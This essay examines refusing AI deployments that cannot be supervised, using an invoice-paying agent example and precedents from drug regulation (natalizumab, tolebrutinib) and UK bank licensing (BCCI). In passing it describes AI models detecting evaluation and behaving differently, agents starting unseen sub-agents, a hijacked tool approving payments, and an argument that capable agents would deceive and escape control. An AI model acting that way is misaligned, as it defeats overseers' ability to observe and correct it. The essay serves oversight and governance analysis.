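# Refusing AI deployments because they cannot be supervised

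## What it means to refuse a deployment because it cannot be supervised

Many products need approval before they go into use. Drug agencies license medicines, financial authorities license firms, and a company's own risk officers may have to sign off before an AI system can access its accounts. Approvers who refuse usually point to damage the product has done, or to tests that have not settled whether it is safe. They could also refuse because nobody will be able to supervise the product once it is in use. Supervising a product means seeing what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it. Monitoring is only the observing part of supervision, in which people collect and check evidence about how the product behaves during use.

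Refusing a deployment because it cannot be supervised means refusing it when adequate supervision is not available at the time of decision, even if nobody has shown that it does harm. Such a deployment is unsupervisable, whatever the reason supervision is unavailable. The rule applies to deployments, so the same AI model can pass when it drafts emails and fail when it controls a bank account. What counts as adequate depends on what can go wrong. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the text game AI Dungeon as an example where supervision is arguably unnecessary, so the lack of an audit trail would be a poor reason to refuse it.

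The rule has no established name. The closest wording from a regulator is in a 2021 *First Supervisory Notice*, in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) called a British arm of the crypto exchange Binance "not capable of being effectively supervised". On AI, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) refers to systems that "cannot be safely tested". *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* uses the word "regulatable", on the grounds that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection".

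### Three grounds for saying no

A company that receives 40,000 invoices a month might want an AI agent to process them. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through software tools instead of only writing text. This one would read each invoice, match it to an order and pay the supplier from the company's bank account. An approver, such as the finance director or a regulator with licensing powers, would have to approve or refuse the deployment.

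Suppose a trial shows that the agent pays forged invoices three times as often as the clerks it would replace, and that the bank recovers only some of the money. Staff can see every payment, recognise the bad ones, and switch the agent off at any time, so supervision is adequate. The approver refuses the deployment because the trial showed harm, and more logging would not remove that reason.

An approver might instead refuse a deployment because there is too little evidence. For example, a vendor might test its agent on 200 invoices, all from one supplier and none forged, and find that it pays every one correctly. This shows little about how the agent would perform at a company with suppliers in thirty countries and a small but steady amount of fraud. If the approver refuses on these grounds, the vendor's next step is to run a more representative test.

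Finally, suppose the vendor properly tested the agent on half a million invoices, including plenty of forgeries, and it beat the clerks. But it will send money by instant transfer, which the bank cannot recall, and pass parts of the work to other agents whose records the company never receives. Nobody at the company can halt a batch once it starts. Lack of supervision is now the only ground for refusal. A 24-hour hold on payments and a complete log might address it, but a second test on a million invoices would not.

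*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why the excellent test isn't enough. Developers mostly test in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently when they are not. A further reason, not taken from the report, is that forgers will adapt once they learn what the agent lets through. The test result therefore becomes less reliable over time, and without supervision nobody knows how quickly.

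Some systems work without human supervision. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for a human to follow, so engineers define strict limits in advance and build them in. This works because the engineers can list every situation that matters. Nobody can list everything that suppliers and fraudsters might do, although a hard cap on each payment still reduces what staff have to catch.

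Cohen and colleagues give a reason for refusal that falls between insufficient evidence and lack of supervision. They argue that an agent able to plan over long horizons far more effectively than people would have an incentive to deceive humans and escape their control. Testing is therefore unlikely to uncover the danger, and no better test is available. They conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. That goes well beyond refusing a deployment, and it depends on an argument about incentives that a sceptic can reject. The invoice case does not need that argument, because the reason to refuse is that money leaves and nobody can follow it.

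### Four abilities, and how to lose each one

Adequate supervision requires the ability to observe, to judge, to intervene in time, and to reconstruct afterwards what happened. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six agencies in five countries wrote together, describes many of the ways to lose these abilities. Two of its scenarios involve agents that approve payments.

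Observation fails when actions happen outside what the operator monitors. The agencies warn that an agent's tools may operate there, and that agents may start sub-agents their operators do not see. If the invoice agent calls an outside currency service and that service moves the money, the company's log may record an exchange rate but not the transfer.

Even a complete log is no use to people who cannot tell a good payment from a bad one. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because everything happens under a trusted identity. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one indispensable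 part of oversight. They argue that a further review can catch a careless reviewer's mistake, but that adding reviewers achieves nothing if they do not understand that type of failure. In the invoice case, reviewers need evidence from another source, such as a delivery note or a phone call to the supplier on the old number.

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to intervene before it happens. If an agent handles 2,000 invoices per working day and a clerk needs four minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 133 hours, the work of about eighteen full-time clerks, which leaves little reason to buy the agent. So the company will check only what some filter flags, or it will have one person click "approve" 2,000 times a day, which Manheim and Homewood would call a veneer of oversight. Reversibility matters as much as speed. A bank that catches fraud after the payment can sometimes still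 reverse it, but not if the payment was an instant transfer that nobody can recall.

It can also be hard to work out what went wrong. Suppose a company's agents sent £80,000 to a fake supplier and the bank recovered it. One agent planned the payment, another retrieved the bank details and a third sent the money, and each kept its own partial log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe almost the same case, in which the logs are fragmented, the agents' reasoning is opaque, and it is difficult to tell which component caused the error. Running the job again may not reproduce the error, since identical prompts can lead to different actions, so the company doesn't know how to prevent a repeat.

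For cases where nobody has a better measure of supervision, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of payments, staff recognise 80% of the bad ones among those, and they recover the money for half of the ones they recognise:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

Supervision then corrects 36% of bad payments, which is a good deal lower than any of the three figures. If any one of them were zero, supervision would correct nothing. Even 36% is an overestimate if forgers find the tenth of payments that nobody monitors, as one would expect them to. The formula also leaves out reconstruction.

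The agencies conclude that monitoring and human oversight are "essential prerequisites" and advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying 40,000 invoices a month is hard to describe as low-risk, but a company can ignore the advice.

### Supervision by whom, and what stands in the way

A claim that nobody can supervise a deployment often turns out to be true of only one party. The developer of the invoice agent may see the model's reasoning text and the pattern of errors across all its customers, but it does not know whether the goods arrived. The company that deploys the agent knows about the goods and sees its own bank account, but may not notice when the developer changes the model. A regulator sees none of this unless it can demand the records, though it might be the only party able to compare many companies. Rao and colleagues found complaints in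 the literature and at their workshops that each party holds only part of the information and that the channels for sharing it are immature. An approver therefore has to ask which party needs which of the four abilities. A contract that gives the company the developer's logs may make an unsupervisable deployment supervisable without any change to the agent.

Some deployments cannot be supervised by any known method. If the company wanted its agent to bargain with other agents in a market where deals close in milliseconds and every payment is final, no person could step in before a loss. More often, supervision is not yet possible. Rao and colleagues describe a field that lacks trusted standards for monitoring methods and in which practitioners often do not know what to measure. Further work can close these gaps, but they can also widen. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that the ability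 to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning may be fragile, and *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems may become harder to audit.

Sometimes the applicant will not allow supervision. The vendor has the logs but declines to hand them over, much as the FCA met direct refusals when it asked for information. Outsiders should be careful about accusing a vendor of this, because they can't easily tell whether it is unable to share the logs or unwilling to pay to do so. Activity logs may contain personal data that the vendor cannot legally share without consent, and its promises to other customers may also prevent sharing.

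An approver can refuse a payments deployment today without knowing why it can't be supervised, because the money is equally hard to follow whatever the reason. But the reason affects what happens next. If the vendor is withholding logs, it can get the refusal reversed the same day by releasing them. If the deployment can't be supervised yet, the approver should list what is missing and set a date to look again. If no known method would work, the approver should say so and tell the applicant to change the deployment, for instance by giving up instant payments.

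### Unexplainable is not the same as unsupervisable

Medicine suggests that people can supervise a system without understanding how it works, though the two are often confused. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. But they can track a drug's effects by questioning patients and testing their blood, and they can lower the dose or stop the drug. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

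A system can also be explainable but impossible to supervise. A ten-line script that pays every invoice under £500 is easy to explain, but nobody can supervise it if it pays by instant transfer and keeps no record.

Requiring explanations is therefore the wrong test for this rule, but explanations can still help people judge a system. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate account, produced after the fact, can improve users' working understanding of a black-box system and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The comparison with medicines is also weak in one respect, because a tablet acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching. If an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being evaluated, its good record under observation is weaker evidence than a drug's, and a view of its reasoning is therefore more valuable.

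### Who has to prove what, and the two ways to be wrong

When the evidence is unclear, the side with the burden of proof loses. For many ordinary goods, that burden is on the authority, so a firm may sell until someone shows harm. Approval regulation puts it on the applicant, who needs official permission, based on required tests, before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a regime deserves serious consideration for frontier AI (the most capable models) once governments have done the preparatory work. Manheim and Homewood hold that the developer or deployer must make the case that its supervision methods are sufficient for the risk, and that pointing to a human in the loop is not enough.

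The applicant seems the right party to bear the burden, since it has the information and can build the log. But "adequate" has no clear upper limit, so an approver who dislikes a product can always ask for one more safeguard. Requiring the approver to name the missing ability and what would supply it makes this harder.

An approver can err by approving a product that does net harm (a false approval) or refusing one that would do net good (a false refusal). Suppose a good invoice agent would save the company £200,000 a year and a bad one would lose it £2 million. Without supervision, approval is worth it on average only if the chance of a bad agent is below 200,000 ÷ 2,200,000, or about 9%. Good supervision lets the approver accept much more doubtful products because it reduces the loss from a bad one. Before counting the cost of supervision, recovering 36% of the loss raises the limit to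 about 14%, and recovering 90% raises it to 50%.

If the test is strong and the stakes are small, perhaps one should estimate the chance that the agent is bad instead of refusing every deployment that cannot be supervised. But without supervision the estimate never improves, and the errors that do surface are a biased sample. For example, a supplier the agent failed to pay will phone, while one it paid twice may keep quiet. Critics of regulators often say that officials refuse too much because false approvals end in scandal while false refusals go unnoticed, but in an unsupervised deployment a false approval can go unnoticed too.

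A false refusal still does harm, because it leaves the work to clerks, who also pay forged invoices and may keep no better records. An approver who requires the agent to keep a log that no clerk ever kept needs a reason to think the agent's failures would be worse. There often is one, because the agent can repeat the same mistake on 2,000 invoices over a lunch break, many more than a clerk would get wrong on a bad day.

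## Drug approval: missing evidence and the return of natalizumab

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section gives seven grounds on which the FDA must refuse approval. Four deal with manufacturing, effectiveness, patents and labels. The other three deal with safety, and a drug can fail on any of them without having hurt anybody.

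### Refusing a drug for want of evidence

An application fails if the company's studies lack "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. It also fails if the results show that the drug is unsafe or don't show that it is safe, or if the FDA has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe". The FDA's regulations, in the eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, list the same grounds in almost the same words.

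The best-known American refusal of a drug was also based on missing evidence. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly sent the application back because the safety data were insufficient. At first nobody had connected the drug with birth defects, but by the time the company withdrew its application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked it to birth defects in thousands of babies.

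Kelsey's decision is a close but not identical precedent for refusing a deployment because it cannot be supervised. She objected to the evidence the company could show before release, and better studies would have met that objection. Her decision did not depend on whether anyone could follow the patients afterwards.

Drug law relies on supervision in less obvious ways. The FDA judges a drug's safety under the conditions of use on its label, which can include regular blood tests, so a drug may be safe only if somebody does the tests. The FDA can also withdraw an approved drug, without finding that it hurt anyone, because its maker never set up a system for keeping the required records or would not let officials see them. It can also reject an application if the applicant will not let inspectors see the relevant facilities and records. Such an applicant is much like an AI vendor that withholds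 its logs.

The rules for experimental drugs go further. A company can give people an unapproved drug that doctors know little about, but the FDA can require investigators to sign an agreement to keep those patients under their personal supervision, and require the company to keep records of what happens. American law therefore already lets supervision substitute for missing evidence. Supervision is strictest when there is the least evidence, and the FDA usually relaxes it when it approves a drug, as it did with natalizumab before having to tighten it again.

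### What 1,100 patients could not show

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec makes under the brand name Tysabri, is an antibody for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which immune cells damage the brain and spinal cord. It keeps white blood cells from crossing out of the blood into inflamed tissue, and patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. Temple (2014), in *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a senior FDA official's account of the case, puts the fall in relapses at about 68% compared with placebo, at a time when patients had few other treatments. The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 on one year of trial data and required the company to supply the second year later. (Because natalizumab is a biological product, the FDA licensed it under a neighbouring statute, but the problem with the evidence was the same.)

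According to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a set of slides by the FDA officials Jones and Katz, about 4,000 patients had taken part in the trials. About 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more. No patient had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Most people carry the JC virus, which causes PML, but it does them no harm unless their immune system weakens.

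That clean record was weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a drug harms a fraction *p* of patients. The chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that a clean trial leaves plausible, set that chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 1,100 patients, 3/*n* is about 2.7 in 1,000, so the trials had ruled out, with 95% confidence, a PML risk above roughly 1 in 370 during the first year or so. They had not ruled out a lower risk. If the true risk was 1 in 1,000, a group of 1,100 would show no cases about a third of the time.

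To rule out a harm that strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a company would have to treat 30,000 people without seeing it. Few companies run trials that large, yet harms that rare do get drugs withdrawn. In a letter refusing approval for another MS drug, the FDA (2025) noted that most drugs withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or a transplant in no more than 1 patient in 10,000, too rarely for trials before approval to detect. Such harms have to be found after the drug is released.

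The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the harm appears while patients are still being monitored. The first two MS patients with PML had taken natalizumab for 28 and 36 months, so a one-year trial could have enrolled 30,000 people and still missed the danger. Doctors had not previously associated PML with MS, so they had little reason to look for it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI, partly because drug regulators usually know which harms to look for. Natalizumab was an exception, because regulators did not know to look for PML.

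### Withdrawal and return

In February 2005, three months after approval, the FDA received reports of two PML cases. Both patients were also taking interferon. Biogen Idec suspended sales, all trials stopped, and the company reviewed its trial records. It found a third case in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, bringing the total to three among about 3,000 patients.

Three cases are enough to show that a risk exists but too few to measure it precisely. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of clinical recommendations for the Middle East and North Africa, puts the rate in the trials at 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, or about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 360. All three patients had taken other drugs that act on the immune system, so it was unclear whether natalizumab alone would have been safer. According to Temple's slides, every early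 case occurred after more than two years of treatment, but Jones and Katz record that the Crohn's patient had received only eight doses.

The benefit was easier to measure. *Natalizumab (Tysabri) Returns* (2006), published in The Medical Letter, an independent bulletin for prescribers, reports that over two years an estimated 17% of patients on natalizumab became more disabled, compared with 29% on placebo. Among 1,000 patients, that is 120 fewer becoming more disabled, against one additional case of PML, or perhaps three. PML is a much worse outcome, but many people would accept that risk. In March 2006, patients who knew the drug could kill them told an FDA advisory committee that they would accept it and wanted the drug back.

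The committee voted unanimously to return natalizumab to the market, and recommended compulsory registration of patients and regular follow-up. By then the company had found no further cases of PML among 1,869 MS patients treated for an average of 120 weeks. The FDA allowed sales again in June 2006. Its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* warned that "No one can predict who will get PML", and that nobody knew how to prevent or treat it.

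The FDA first approved natalizumab without a compulsory registry, when nobody knew of the harm. It approved the drug again, with heavy restrictions, after learning that it had killed people. The second approval was conditional, so it held only while the company met stated conditions. One cannot cleanly separate the effect of the tracking on this decision from that of the extra trial data or the shortage of other treatments, but the committee did not propose putting the drug back on sale without tracking.

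The pause also harmed patients. About 7,000 people had received at least one dose when sales stopped, and the drug stayed off the market for about fifteen months. If the benefit in the trial built up evenly over time, losing the drug for that long would have raised the share of patients who got worse by about 7.5 percentage points, or roughly 500 people. That is a high estimate, because many of them could go back to older drugs instead of taking nothing. At 1 case in 1,000, continued treatment might have given seven of them PML, but nobody knew the PML rate in 2005, and it could have been much higher.

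### How TOUCH controls each dose

The restrictions are called the TOUCH Prescribing Program. Only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres may handle natalizumab in the United States, and only enrolled patients may receive it. Before treatment begins, the doctor obtains an MRI scan of the brain, because PML and MS can cause similar symptoms and an earlier scan helps to tell them apart. The doctor sees the patient again after three months, at six months, and every six months after that, and Biogen Idec receives regular reports.

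Staff at the infusion centre also complete a checklist before every infusion. If the patient answers "yes" to any question, staff do not give the infusion until the prescriber specifically permits it. If the centre does not return the checklist, the company, with some allowances, sends no more of the drug for that patient, so the check does not depend on the centre being conscientious. Jones and Katz describe withholding the drug as the way to ensure that no patient receives natalizumab without the check.

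This gives the FDA a count of both PML cases and people treated. Most side-effect reporting provides only the number of cases, so 50 reports might mean that a drug is dangerous or just that many people take it.

TOUCH is weakest at correction. A doctor who spots PML early can withhold further doses, but the natalizumab already given remains in the patient's body. Replacing the patient's blood plasma clears the drug faster, but Jones and Katz report that most patients treated this way then suffer an inflammatory reaction as their immune system recovers. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation, which would give TOUCH a poor score for the individual patient because remediation is so low. TOUCH's records help later patients more, because doctors can use them to avoid giving the drug to the people most likely to get PML.

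### What the records taught

It took several years to work out who those people were. Two new cases appeared in 2008, both in European patients taking natalizumab alone, which ended the hope that the drug was dangerous only in combination. By February 2012 there were 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren et al., 2012), which the drug's makers funded, broke that average down by three risk factors: antibodies to the JC virus, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and time on treatment.

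Blood samples from before the diagnosis existed for 54 of the MS patients who developed PML, and all 54 had the antibodies. For patients without antibodies, Bloomgren and colleagues estimated the risk at 0.09 per 1,000 or less. For patients with antibodies, earlier immunosuppressants and 25 to 48 months of treatment, they estimated 11.1 per 1,000, more than a hundred times as high. Temple gives later figures for patients with antibodies, by which time the number of cases had reached 401:

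| Months on natalizumab | PML per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | PML per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | under 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 | 3 | 13 |
| 49–72 | 7 | 9 |

In 2006, doctors could tell patients only that the risk from natalizumab was about 1 in 1,000 and might rise. A few years later, they could use a blood test to tell some patients that their risk was low and advise others to consider stopping after two years. A larger trial before approval would not have revealed these differences unless the company had kept tens of thousands of people in it for four years.

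TOUCH, the compulsory tracking program, was part of a wider effort. It covers only the United States, and Bloomgren and colleagues also used clinical studies and a Swedish registry. The antibody finding depended on stored blood samples. It is hard to say how much slower the rest of the effort would have been without TOUCH.

Tracking did not quickly reduce the harm either. *Updated incidence of natalizumab-associated PML* (2019), which uses Biogen's data, reports a PML incidence of 4.08 per 1,000 among 201,384 patients by July 2019, or roughly 820 people. That rate is above the upper end of the confidence interval from the original trials. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for patients taking a drug for years longer than anyone in the trial did.

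The cumulative figure had at least levelled off by mid-2016. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* found that new cases had become less frequent in France since 2013, possibly because doctors were using the antibody test. Researchers also used the TOUCH database to compare dosing schedules. *Controversies in neuroimmunology* describes analyses in which patients with longer gaps between infusions had an 88% or 94% lower risk of PML, depending on the comparison. These analyses were not randomized, and longer gaps might only delay the infection. Still, the question is useful, and researchers could study it because the database covered every American patient on the drug.

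In slides from around 2011, Jones and Katz end their summary of TOUCH with the question "Does it really help?" It plainly helped with learning about the risk, but it is much less clear whether it saved many of the patients who were already infected.

### When weekly blood tests were not enough

The company submitted TOUCH as a plan to get its drug back on sale, so the FDA had plenty of leverage. It had much less over drugs already on the market. It could ask the maker for a study or a warning, or threaten to withdraw the drug, but it had few options in between. In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), an enforceable plan for managing a drug's dangers. A REMS can restrict a drug to certified prescribers and pharmacies, make a laboratory result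 a condition of dispensing, or put every patient in a registry. The FDA can fine companies that break the rules.

The Act also lets the FDA refuse a drug because the plan for supervising it is inadequate. This was one of the FDA's reasons for refusing tolebrutinib in December 2025. Tolebrutinib is a tablet for a form of MS in which patients steadily get worse without relapses. Six of about 2,700 trial participants had met Hy's Law, a set of criteria for drug injury severe enough to impair the liver's function. One of them died after a liver transplant. By a common rule of thumb, about a tenth of patients who meet these criteria will die or need a transplant, which would mean around 1 in 4,500 people taking tolebrutinib.

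The company had switched to weekly blood tests during its trials and offered to make them compulsory under a REMS. After the switch, no patient died or needed a transplant. The FDA was not persuaded, because serious liver injuries had still occurred under weekly testing, including one more Hy's Law case in which the patient's enzyme levels rose rapidly. It concluded that some patients in a larger population would suffer severe injury despite the tests. It agreed that tolebrutinib would need a REMS, but rejected the company's proposal and said it could not approve the drug without an adequate one.

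Giovannoni (2026), who sat on the trial's steering committee and declares other conflicts of interest, objects in *Tolebrutinib liver safety* that patients would need intensive testing for only about twelve weeks, because all six Hy's Law cases began within 90 days. Giovannoni proposes that during this period pharmacies release one week's tablets at a time, and only after an acceptable blood result. The proposal resembles the TOUCH checklist and addresses a real weakness, since Giovannoni cites insurance data showing that patients on another drug, bosentan, missed mandatory monthly liver tests.

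However, the absence of deaths and transplants under weekly testing is weak support for the plan, because by Giovannoni's figures about 920 patients were tested weekly. For a group that size, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 300 for the rate of these outcomes, many times higher than the rates that have led the FDA to withdraw other drugs. Only one of the roughly 2,000 patients on the earlier schedule had died, so the next 920 would probably have had no deaths even if weekly tests did nothing.

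Liver enzymes can also rise quickly. In one patient, an enzyme went from 1.6 to 13 times the upper limit of normal between week 4 and week 5. Giovannoni fairly uses this case to show that monthly tests are too infrequent, but it also shows how much can go wrong between weekly tests. Giovannoni accepts that monitoring would reduce the risk without removing it. The FDA and Giovannoni therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much of the remaining risk these patients should be allowed to take.

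Tolebrutinib is the closest of these cases to a refusal over supervision, but the FDA refused it because it had evidence of harm and doubted the benefit. Most of the effect seemed to come from the 13% of participants with active inflammation on their first scan, who could already take other drugs. For everyone else, the estimate was compatible with no effect. If the benefit had been as clear as natalizumab's, the same weekly tests might have been enough for approval. The FDA also told the company what might lead it to reconsider, including more data on how weekly testing affects severe liver injury.

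### Promising to find out later

Approving a drug first and studying it further later works only if the later studies are done. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2014) followed up the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, the first full year after the new Act. The companies had made 85 commitments to run further studies, and by 2013 they had fulfilled 26 (31%).

Some of the other 59 may not yet have been due, and a long-term safety study can legitimately take more than five years. But companies have less reason to finish a study once the drug is approved, because they can sell it whether or not they finish, and the results might hurt sales. The FDA can threaten to withdraw the drug, but the threat is less credible because everyone involved knows that patients already rely on it.

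The TOUCH checklist avoids this problem because its penalty is small and nearly automatic. One missing form delays one patient's next infusion, and the FDA does not have to hold a hearing. An approver who wants conditions to last should prefer this arrangement to a promise of a report in five years, at least where the product needs regular resupply, as natalizumab does. It also helps that patients have to come to a clinic to get the drug.

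### What caution costs

Economists have long argued that the FDA's demands for evidence cause deaths as well as expense. After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove that a new drug worked and stopped drugs from going on sale automatically when the FDA failed to object in time. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and concluded that patients had lost far more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding useless ones. In the same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain over the decade to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Wardell called this the "drug lag", which became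 the common name for it.

Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962, and FDA officials argued that the missing drugs were mostly minor variations on old ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that reading, the law did real damage, but much of the decline would have happened without it.

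The lag has since largely disappeared. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) studied new drugs from the first decade of this century that both American and European regulators approved, and found that the FDA approved nearly two-thirds of them first. The FDA still required evidence of safety and effectiveness, so having an approval system does not inevitably cause delays like those of the 1960s and 1970s.

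These studies measure the harm caused by demanding evidence before a drug's release. Supervision afterwards could reduce that harm by letting an agency approve the drug on less data, but it can also cause patients to lose access to the drug, as happened with clozapine.

Doctors generally consider the antipsychotic clozapine the most effective drug for schizophrenia (The Medical Letter, 2025). It often works when other drugs have failed, and it lowers the risk of suicide more than they do. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a sometimes fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The REMS for clozapine, which dated from 2015, required prescribers, pharmacies and patients to enrol, and required reports of the patients' blood counts.

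In February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the programme, and it formally ended it on 13 June. In its notice, the FDA (2025) said it did so because the programme was no longer necessary and might keep patients from getting treatment. The danger remained. ACCP's *Clozapine Update April 2025* (2025) explains that the FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies no longer need the results before they hand over the drug.

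This is the same kind of lock that Giovannoni proposes for tolebrutinib and that TOUCH applies to natalizumab. It stops a dose when a test result is bad, but also when the result is late, the paperwork is lost, or the patient was too ill to get to the clinic. Being too ill to attend is not unusual for someone with severe schizophrenia, and missing the drug can itself be dangerous for them.

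## Binance and the UK rule that a firm must be open to supervision

Drug regulators mostly weigh supervision together with a drug's benefits and dangers, but British financial law makes it a separate requirement. A financial firm must be open to effective supervision to get and keep a licence, and the regulator can act against a firm that fails this requirement without showing that it has harmed anyone. The rule stems from the case of a bank whose regulators, spread across dozens of countries, each supervised only part of it.

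### BCCI, a bank without a lead supervisor

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened its first London branch in 1972 and grew to about 400 branches in 73 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and its main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but it did much of its business in Britain. Regulators around the world seized it in July 1991, after its auditors reported an enormous fraud.

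In 1983, bank supervisors agreed that the authority in a parent company's home country should supervise the whole group, an approach called consolidated supervision. For BCCI, that authority was Luxembourg's. According to *International Banking* (1994), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Luxembourg authority found this nearly impossible because 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction. It told the other regulators this in 1985 and suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company so that the Bank of England could take the lead. Instead, the regulators formed an informal "college" to share information, which first met in June 1988, and no regulator was in charge of supervising the whole bank.

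This also made evidence of harm harder to interpret, because a regulator who can see only one branch cannot easily tell whether wrongdoing there extends to the rest of the bank. In 1988 American authorities arrested BCCI staff in Tampa, Florida, for laundering drug money. The bank went on operating in the United States and Britain because regulators in both countries thought the problem was confined to local managers, as the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Norman Lamont, later told Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

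By 1976, New York State had turned down BCCI's attempts to enter American banking because the bank had no suitable primary regulator. This was an especially clear case of refusal over supervision, and it came fifteen years before the fraud was exposed. But the refusal did not keep BCCI out. In 1991 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, alleged that BCCI had illegally acquired large holdings in American banks without approval, and BCCI was still operating in New York when the Bank of England closed it.

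### The laws that followed

Lord Justice Bingham, the judge who investigated BCCI's supervision for the British government, thought the most important lesson was that banking groups should not be allowed structures that prevent supervisors from seeing their business clearly. Lamont accepted this and promised the Bank of England explicit powers to refuse or revoke a bank's authorisation if a complex structure or foreign secrecy obstructed supervision. Bingham wanted supervisors to pay more attention to suspect banks, not to supervise every bank more strictly.

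The United States had already acted through the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, which requires a foreign bank to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening an American branch. Under the US Code (2014), the Federal Reserve may not approve the branch, with one exception, unless the bank is subject to comprehensive consolidated supervision in its home country. The bank must also have supplied the information needed to assess its application. A well-run bank from a country with weak supervision could therefore fail the test.

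The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) gave other countries a similar test. The committee is a forum of central bankers and bank supervisors, and its standards are not legally binding. Under the standards, when a foreign bank wants to enter a country, that country should check that the bank's home supervisor receives information on the whole group, can verify it, and can block company structures that hinder supervision. Both countries should consent to the new office and agree that each may collect information from its own banks' offices in the other.

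If the home supervisor cannot meet these standards and is not trying to, the host country should keep the bank out, or admit it under restrictions and supervise the local offices itself. Requiring the host to supervise is sensible because it prevents a host country from approving a bank on the assumption that somebody else is watching it. The committee also told host countries to give credit to home supervisors who were still building the necessary powers. GAO judged the American test stricter because it left less room for exceptions.

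The European Union extended the idea beyond banks to insurers and investment firms with Directive 95/26/EC, which the European Parliament and Council (1995) adopted that June. The directive defined "close links" as one company controlling another or holding at least 20% of its votes or capital. National authorities could license a firm only if neither its close links nor the laws of a non-EU country that applied to a linked company would prevent effective supervision. Member states had until July 1996 to put this into national law. EU Monitor's *Directive 1995/26* (1995) shows that later EU laws replaced the directive in stages between 2000 and 2015.

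### What the UK condition requires

Britain kept the requirement as one of its threshold conditions, which a firm must meet to get a licence and continue to meet afterwards. The FCA Handbook's *COND 2 The threshold conditions* traces part of the wording to the "Post-BCCI Directive". Under the Effective Supervision condition, the FCA must be able to supervise a firm effectively, given all its circumstances. These include how complex its activities and products are, how it organises its business, and whether its group, its close links or the foreign laws that govern them are likely to hinder supervision.

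In practice, the test is largely about information. The FCA considers whether it is likely to receive enough information, from the firm and from those closely linked to it, to judge whether the firm is following the rules. It also considers whether the firm is "ready, willing and organised" to deal openly with regulators, and whether anyone can assess the whole group's finances with confidence. That is difficult if the group has no audited consolidated accounts or its companies use different auditors. BCCI, for example, split its audit between two firms until 1987.

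None of these factors is a finding of harm. Complexity alone does not disqualify a firm either, since most large banks are complex and still have licences. The FCA has to judge whether a firm is so complex that the FCA cannot get the information it needs to supervise it. That leaves the FCA a lot of discretion, and the Binance case is useful because the FCA published its reasoning.

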